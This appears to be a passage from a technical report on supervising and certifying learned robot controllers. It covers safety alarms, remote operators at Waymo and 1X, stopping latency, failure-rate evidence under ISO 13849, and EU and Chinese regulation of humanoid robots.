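To find $r$ with 25 stopped runs, the method scores each of the 25 unsafe states against the other 24 and ranks the results. If the user accepts missing 20% of unsafe runs, the threshold is the 21st-lowest score. The method doesn't need to hold back any data, which matters with so few examples. The lowest miss rate that 25 examples can support is 1 in 26, or about 4%.

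In a simulation, a small drone flew across a room with obstacles its planner didn't know about, and it crashed in 52% of runs. With the alarm set to a 20% miss rate and each run ending at the first alarm, none of 50 test flights crashed, though stopping often makes that easy to achieve. In a more useful version, the drone responded to an alarm about its planned path by steering towards a recorded safe flight. With a 10% miss rate, crashes fell to 14%, and the drone often found its way around the obstacles.

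Forbidding the planner to enter the suspect region worked less well, and the drone crashed in 32% of runs. It avoided the places where it had crashed before but hit the corners of the obstacles instead. The person's feedback was about the drone's old behavior, so it didn't cover these new crashes.

The method also works from camera images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Alarms trained on part of this data kept to the chosen miss rate on average. But the alarm can't recognise a danger that was missing from its training data. When the training flights left out one group of obstacles, the miss rate rose as the drone met that group more often. When a quarter of the training flights started on the same side of the room as those obstacles, the miss rate stayed close to the intended 5%.

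The guarantee also doesn't ensure that an alarm leaves enough time to respond. Feldman and colleagues count an alarm as a success even if it comes at the moment when the person would have stopped the run. If that person tended to press the button just before impact, the alarm may also come just before impact. They suggest stopping runs early, or going back afterward and marking a state several steps before the failure. The number of steps needed depends on who or what has to respond.

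### Remote assistance for Waymo's cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. The cars were giving more than 400,000 rides a week, so even if every agent worked without a break, they could spend an average of at most 1.8 minutes on each ride.

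The agents therefore don't watch the cars continuously. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, such as a blocked lane, it sends an agent a question. The agent sends back advice, which the software may reject. Waymo told Congress that its staff have never driven its cars remotely on American roads. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that some staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph.

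The ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers an inquiry to seven companies, all of which refused to disclose this. Markey is a critic of the industry who has campaigned for regulation (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026), but most of the report's figures come from the companies' own replies. Tesla, for example, told him that its staff can take over a car and drive it remotely at up to 10 mph.

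The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report contrasts this with a finding by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. One incident is little evidence of how often this happens, but it shows that a person can introduce errors as well as correct them, and that the car's own check did not catch this error.

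### From the first sign of danger to a standstill

To stop a robot from a distance, someone has to see the danger, decide, and send a command, and the robot then has to brake. The total time is

$$T = t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{to person}} + t_{\text{react}} + t_{\text{to robot}} + t_{\text{brake}}$$

Take the arm from the earlier braking example, which moves at 1 m/s, needs 0.1 seconds to register a danger and brakes in 0.4 seconds. Waymo reports a median delay of 0.15 seconds in each direction for its American centres. Suppose the person is already watching the right screen with a finger on the button, and needs one second to react. Then

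$$0.1 + 0.15 + 1.0 + 0.15 + 0.4 = 1.8 \text{ seconds}$$

and the hand travels 1.6 m before it stops. An onboard check that could do the same without a person would stop the hand in 0.5 seconds and 30 cm.

A faster network would help only a little. Someone in the same room, using no network, would still need 1.5 seconds, and the hand would travel 1.3 m in that time. A slow connection can noticeably lengthen the response. Waymo's median delay to its agents abroad is 0.25 seconds each way, which brings the total to 2 seconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey gives a worst case of 0.5 seconds each way for another company, May Mobility, which would bring the total to 2.5 seconds. Its report also cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can already make remote driving dangerous. A car at Tesla's limit of 10 mph travels 1.3 m in 0.3 seconds.

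The one-second reaction is generous to the human. An agent who is busy with another robot first has to look at the scene and work out what is happening. If that takes ten seconds, the total is nearly 11. These totals can be set against the time in which various accidents unfold:

| Hazard | Time until harm | Could a remote person prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| A mug slips 40 cm above someone's lap | 0.3 s | No |
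| A humanoid is about to hit the floor, as in SafeFall | 0.4 s | No |
| A hand moves at 1 m/s towards someone 50 cm away | 0.5 s | No, but an onboard stop could |
| A humanoid walks at 1.4 m/s towards stairs 5 m away | 3.6 s | Only if already watching |
| A bath fills with water that is too hot | Minutes | Yes, if they get a call |
| A robot plans to heat a metal bowl | Not yet started | Yes, if it asks |

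Even an attentive supervisor would have little time to spare on the stairs. The Unitree G1 took up to 1.3 seconds to come to a balanced stand, compared with 0.4 seconds for the arm, so the total would be up to 2.7 of the 3.6 seconds available.

So a remote person can't prevent the blows, drops and falls that make up most of the sudden accidents described earlier. An alarm based on longer-range predictions would help, but WAtcher predicts images only about a second ahead, which is less time than the person needs. An automatic check can instead bring the robot to a safe state first and then call someone, who has time to decide whether to resume, change the plan or give up.

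That arrangement works only if the robot has a safe state to wait in. Companies told Markey that their cars often pull over when a car loses contact with the remote agent, which assumes that the car can pull over without advice. Some tasks, like lifting a patient, have no safe state partway through, so any human helper has to be in the room before the task begins.

### A remote operator in the living room

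The best-known example of remote help for home robots is NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X. OODA Loop's *1X NEO household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* gives a price of at least $20,000, or about $500 a month to rent. 1X planned to deliver the first units to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*.

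1X's product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as autonomous by default. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely, and the robot learns from the session. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, these operators wear virtual-reality headsets and work at times the owner has scheduled. It is less clear how much NEO does by itself. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes it in October as a robot that works under an operator's control, and OODA Loop notes that 1X hasn't specified which functions will be fully autonomous.

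An operator who guides the arms through a chore replaces the task policy. This avoids a world model's mistakes, and a person can see that a knife is close to someone's hand. But the operator sees everything slightly late. With the delays of Waymo's American centres, even an instant response would reach the robot 0.3 seconds after an event in the kitchen. A hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 15 cm in that time. At 8 m/s, the top speed of NEO's hands and too fast for unloading a dishwasher, it would travel 2.4 m.

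A person's commands therefore need checking too. In the tests with the bag of Skittles, a latent filter successfully checked the commands of someone controlling the arm remotely. NEO also has protection that doesn't depend on the operator. It weighs 30 kg, has a soft outer structure and covered joints, and moves its limbs with light tendon drives.

Outside the booked sessions, the robot has little supervision. 1X's launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot Order Today*, describes it doing chores while the owner relaxes or works nearby. Owners can also monitor it through an app, but an owner reading on the sofa isn't supervising it for safety and could easily be in its way.

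### Watching robots that rarely fail

The timing above assumes that the supervisor is paying attention, which people do badly when almost nothing happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps. A more reliable robot makes the problem worse because failures are even rarer.

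A person sitting in the machine can also step in too late, even with no network delay. In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which would have been enough time for a driver to brake, but the safety driver was looking away from the road until about a second before the crash.

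Alarms spare people from staring at a screen, but too many of them produce alarm fatigue, in which people start to dismiss alarms without looking. WAtcher refuses about one in 12 one-second chunks, at the rate worked out earlier. If every refusal went to a person, one robot would generate five calls a minute, nearly all of them false. Someone responsible for 43 robots, as at Waymo, would get over 200 a minute. Nobody could examine that many, so the sensible response would be to approve everything.

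Defenders of alarms reply that a well-designed system would call a person far less often, and results from WAtcher partly support this. It handles most refusals by itself, and needed a protective stop in only three of 160 simulated trials. If these trials were about as long as those in the larger test, each robot would need help roughly every 22 minutes. A person overseeing 43 robots would still get a call about every half minute. They could just about keep up if each call took half a minute to resolve, but they would have no spare time when two robots called at once.

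Better information reduces the human's workload further. Feldman and colleagues' alarm raised fewer false alarms when it used safe runs as well as unsafe ones, with the same limit on misses. KnowNo's questions are also easier to answer than a bare alarm because they list the few remaining options. But a person who is interrupted in more than nine out of ten tasks may well start picking the first option, which would violate the assumption behind KnowNo's guarantee.

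Calling less often also makes each call harder to handle. A supervisor who hears from a robot once a week has to work out what it was doing, what it is holding and who is in the room, and may be out of practice at controlling it. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions can save money, but that withholding help the robot needs can make it less safe. A company that pays its agents by the hour will notice the saving before it notices any loss of safety.

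## How much evidence would show that the checks are good enough?

Before a company lets a robot run without someone watching it, it needs to know how often the robot's own checks fail. Researchers usually report results as a percentage of trials or hazards, but safety engineers ask for the number of dangerous failures per hour. Sárosi found that humanoid research lags behind the technology in using key safety standards, so few papers try to convert their percentages into hourly rates.

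### Performance levels

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety functions of machine control systems, grades each function, such as stopping a robot arm when someone crosses a light curtain, from level a (lowest) to level e. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means a rate of between one dangerous failure per ten million hours and one per million hours. At the upper limit, a function in use day and night would fail dangerously about once in 114 years.

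Engineers calculate this rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose that in ten million hours the sensor would fail dangerously twice, the safety controller once and the brake circuit three times. If any of these failures disables the stop, the total is six in ten million hours, which is within level d. The higher levels also require duplicated or self-testing parts. These rates don't include design errors, so the standard relies on a disciplined development process to prevent them.

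A learned check doesn't wear out like a brake. Given the same images, it can make the same mistake on its first day and its last, and the harm depends on how often the robot meets such images. A rough conversion is

$$\text{missed hazards per hour} = H \times m$$

where $H$ is the number of hazardous actions the task policy proposes per hour and $m$ the share that the check misses. In the earlier example based on WAtcher, one chunk in 1,000 was hazardous, each chunk lasted a second, and the check missed 8% of hazards. That makes 3.6 hazards and 0.29 misses per hour, nearly 300,000 times the upper limit of level d. To meet the limit, the check could miss only one hazard in 3.6 million. The comparison is harsh because many of WAtcher's hazards were light knocks, but no plausible allowance for that would close the gap.

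Safety engineers use percentages for functions that are rarely needed. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in electronic control systems, has a separate scale for functions needed no more than once a year. Its lowest level allows the function to fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. A check that misses 8% of dangerous actions would fall within that range, but the scale would apply only if the robot proposed a dangerous action no more than once a year. A task policy that proposes fewer dangerous actions would therefore help as much as a better check.

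### Three million hours without a failure

Engineers can also try to measure the failure rate directly. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

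Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the length of test needed to show that a rate is below the upper limit of each level:

| Level | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 13 days |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| c | 3 in 1,000,000 | 1 million | 14 months |
| d | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
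| e | 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million | 34 years |

A single dangerous failure during the test would raise the test time required for level d to about 4.7 million hours. Even if Agility's earlier Digits had no dangerous failures in their 65,000 hours, that record would show only that the rate of such failures was below one in about 22,000 hours.

LatentCBF had no spills in 60 attempts with the Skittles bag. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of a spill, the chance of 60 clean attempts is $(1-p)^{60}$, which falls to 5% at $p = 4.9\%$. So the result is compatible with a spill in about one attempt out of 20. If each attempt lasted a minute, the trial would cover one hour of operation, and the upper bound would be about three failures per hour.

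Even that bound assumes that future runs resemble those in the trial. Repeated attempts with the same bag from the same position provide less information than attempts in 60 different kitchens.

Sixty runs can be plenty to show that a check helps. On the real arm, WAtcher's check reduced hazardous runs from 43 to 6 out of 60, a difference far too large to be chance. But the true share of hazardous runs with the check could still be as high as 19%.

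### What an update does to the evidence

A large fleet could accumulate three million hours fairly quickly, as Waymo's mileage suggests, but its software would probably change before then. Suppose 1,000 robots work eight hours a day and receive a new model every 30 days. Each version runs for 240,000 hours. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 12.5 times the limit for level d, and the count of hours starts again with the next release.

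Starting from zero may be too strict, because successive versions are often similar. Engineers could give older hours less weight, for example by halving the weight with each release. The fleet would then never have more than 480,000 effective hours, however long it operated. Choosing the weight also requires judgement, because a small change in the network's numbers can introduce a serious fault.

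Even if engineers update only the task policy and leave the check unchanged, the check's calibration can become unreliable because the new policy proposes different actions, as Mittal and Gupta found. Engineers can replay recorded hazards to test whether a new version still catches them, but the recordings won't contain hazards that only the new policy creates.

### Simulation, staged hazards and incident reports

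Simulation can supply the hours. A thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed would complete three million hours of testing in 30 hours. But the resulting bound applies only to accidents that the simulator can produce. If the simulated mugs contain no liquid, testing will never reveal a spill. Perlo and colleagues use the term "reality gap" for the difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to act as intended in the physical world, and the same gap affects tests. WAtcher's check, for example, did much worse on the real arm when its training data came only from simulation.

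Engineers can use real testing time more efficiently by staging hazards, such as putting a bottle in the arm's path instead of waiting for someone to leave one there. If the check catches the danger in all of 300 varied trials, its miss rate for that danger is below 1% with 95% confidence. Suppose the robot meets such a bottle once every 100 hours in normal use. To meet the limit for level d, the check would then need a miss rate below 1 in 10,000, and showing that with the same confidence would take 30,000 staged trials without a miss. At a minute each, those trials would take 500 hours, far less than three million. But engineers would still have to measure how often bottles get in the way, and they can't stage hazards they haven't thought of.

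Incident reports can reveal those unexpected hazards, though often only after someone is hurt. They provide an accident rate only if companies also report hours of operation. The news reports of humanoid accidents described earlier rarely identified the control software. Near misses would be more informative because there are more of them, but a check won't record one if it fails to detect the danger.

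### Testing one world model inside another

A learned world model is attractive for testing because it can simulate things that are hard to program, such as towels and spilled food. But a model that tends to predict success can let a dangerous policy pass, which is the most serious error in a safety test.

Suppose the simulator reproduces a share $s$ of the accidents that would really happen. After $n$ simulated hours without an accident, the bound on the real rate is $3/(s\,n)$. In *World Models Dream of Success*, an ordinary world model made 90% of a physical arm's failures resemble successes, and extra training on failures reduced this to 33%. If accidents followed the same pattern, $s$ would rise from 0.10 to 0.67, and the number of simulated hours needed for level d would fall from 30 million to 4.5 million. Dividing by $s$ works only if the simulator misses accidents at random, because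 more simulated hours won't reveal a kind of accident it never reproduces, such as a mug slipping.

To validate such a simulator, engineers would need recordings that neither model had seen in training, including many real failures. They would replay the robot's commands in the simulator and count how many real accidents it showed as harmless. WorldOracle makes a similar comparison, though it doesn't measure injury rates. Showing that the simulator reproduces at least 99% of accidents of one type would take about 300 examples without a miss. They should also use the simulator to predict the accident rates of several unfamiliar policies and compare these with the rates in real trials. They would have to repeat at least part of this work whenever either model changed.

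The two models also need to be independent, or they may miss the same problems. Without this validation, a learned simulator is still useful for finding failures, since engineers can confirm each one on a real robot, but they can learn much less from a lack of failures.

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027. It sets requirements for a machine's design instead of a numerical failure rate. For example, errors in the control system's logic must not create hazardous situations, and the machine must not drop anything it is holding, which, read literally, would include a mug of coffee. If an objective can't be met with current technology, the manufacturer has to come as close as possible.

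Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must also stay within a defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. A runtime check would therefore need to log what it refused and why. The records are only for demonstrating compliance to an authority that gives reasons for asking, so they won't automatically become a public source of data on near misses.

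The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, but it doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that sells certification services, argues that a trained network qualifies even if it stops learning before anyone uses it, because its behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, nearly every filter in this report would need outside assessment. The regulation also gives some support to the opposite reading, since it refers to hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" after it goes on sale, and a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve in that sense.

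The outside assessment applies to learning systems that ensure safety functions, not to every learned controller. A manufacturer that adds a learned safety filter could therefore face more scrutiny than one that lets a world-action model move the robot without any safety check. The second manufacturer would still have to meet the general safety requirements but could often assess its own compliance.

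The regulation treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, and it either creates a new hazard or raises a risk enough to require certain extra protection. A planned monthly model update would seem to fall outside that definition. Manufacturers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years, but the log doesn't show how much testing a new version needs.

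It is also unclear which home robots the regulation applies to. It excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on electrical or radio equipment, but its definitions don't make clear whether a humanoid robot that washes dishes counts as a household appliance.

### The AI Act after the July changes

In 2025, Perlo and colleagues called the overlap between the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act confusing and tangled. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed most of that overlap in July 2026. The AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. These cover risk management, training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, monitoring after sale, and the reporting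 of serious incidents.

The guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. But for at least part of the period from January 2027 to August 2028, manufacturers may have to follow the Machinery Regulation without the additions. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect of the additions will depend on what the Commission writes. It also found in August that no harmonised standards on AI, which would give manufacturers a recognised way to show compliance, were available under the regulation. Until such standards exist, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards and take account of the latest science.

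The Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A runtime safety filter clearly fits the first part. A world-action model is harder to classify. Its developer might describe it as automation, which doesn't count as a safety function, but it could still fall under the second part because a wrong movement could injure someone. Neither the definition nor the upcoming requirements specify an acceptable miss rate.

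### Standards still in preparation

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that must balance actively. According to the proposal for ISO 25785-1, as presented by the British manufacturing association MTA, existing standards cover robot arms, driverless trucks and robots outside industry, but not these robots. By June 2026, ISO had a committee draft out for consultation. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of work to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which points to publication around mid-2028.

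The draft covers only workplaces that are closed to the public or restrict its access. It does not cover homes, care facilities, or robots whose travel is entirely under an operator's control. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. ISO's public summary covers significant hazards in general and has no separate requirement for learned controllers or checks. Serbia's standards institute (ISS) lists the planned European version, *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026), under the Machinery Regulation, so the standard might eventually help manufacturers show compliance.

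ISO/IEC TS 22440 deals with AI in safety functions more directly. According to BSI, existing functional safety standards don't fully address AI, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), offers guidance, and TS 22440 is meant to turn that guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the uses TS 22440 covers, including AI inside a safety function and a conventional safety function that guards an AI system. Engineers are to apply TS 22440 together with the existing standards, so it doesn't replace performance levels. Its third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

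China has moved faster on humanoids. Its first six national standards for them take effect on April 1, 2027. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, set a minimum success rate of 90% for grasping rigid objects with one arm, and specify a common simulation platform. The platform should make robots from different companies easier to compare. But the grasping figure measures competence rather than safety, and a robot could pass while failing one grasp in ten. In early December, China also invited comments on plans for mandatory standards, including one on mechanical safety, according to 新华网's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026).

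### What to certify

Engineers can certify a simple independent layer that limits force, speed and distance, rather than the learned model, and assume that the model may command anything. They can calculate the layer's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, and monthly model updates don't change the layer's rate. This is the most practical way to reach level d today.

Such a layer doesn't protect against dangers it can't measure, such as spills and scalds. It may also still depend on a learned component, like the people detector in Digit 5. That detector would need its own evidence, and possibly an outside assessment.

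The alternative is a safety case for the whole system, which is a written argument that a particular robot is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. For a robot serving coffee, the manufacturer might argue that it can detect a poor grip, that it won't lift the mug until the grip is good, and that it can always put the mug down safely. Tests would have to support each claim, and an assessor would look for gaps. A safety case can cover a learned filter and dangers that no distance sensor can measure.

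Critics worry that a long argument can make weak evidence look strong. In October 2025, a contributor to the thread *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* on the System Safety mailing list complained about people who feed data into a system and "cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He wanted them to manage requirements and versions properly and to provide solid proof that the concept works. But he also imagined having to defend leaving out an AI system that would have prevented an accident. A check that catches most spills can be worth installing even if nobody can certify it.

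The two approaches can be combined. The independent layer would handle collisions at a proven failure rate, and the safety case would cover the remaining dangers, counting only as much risk reduction from the learned filter as its tests support. On current evidence, that reduction would be modest. The manufacturer could also rely less on the filter by removing hazards before adding protective devices, as the Machinery Regulation requires where possible. For example, serving the coffee lukewarm in a cup with a lid would prevent most scalds whatever the world model predicted.
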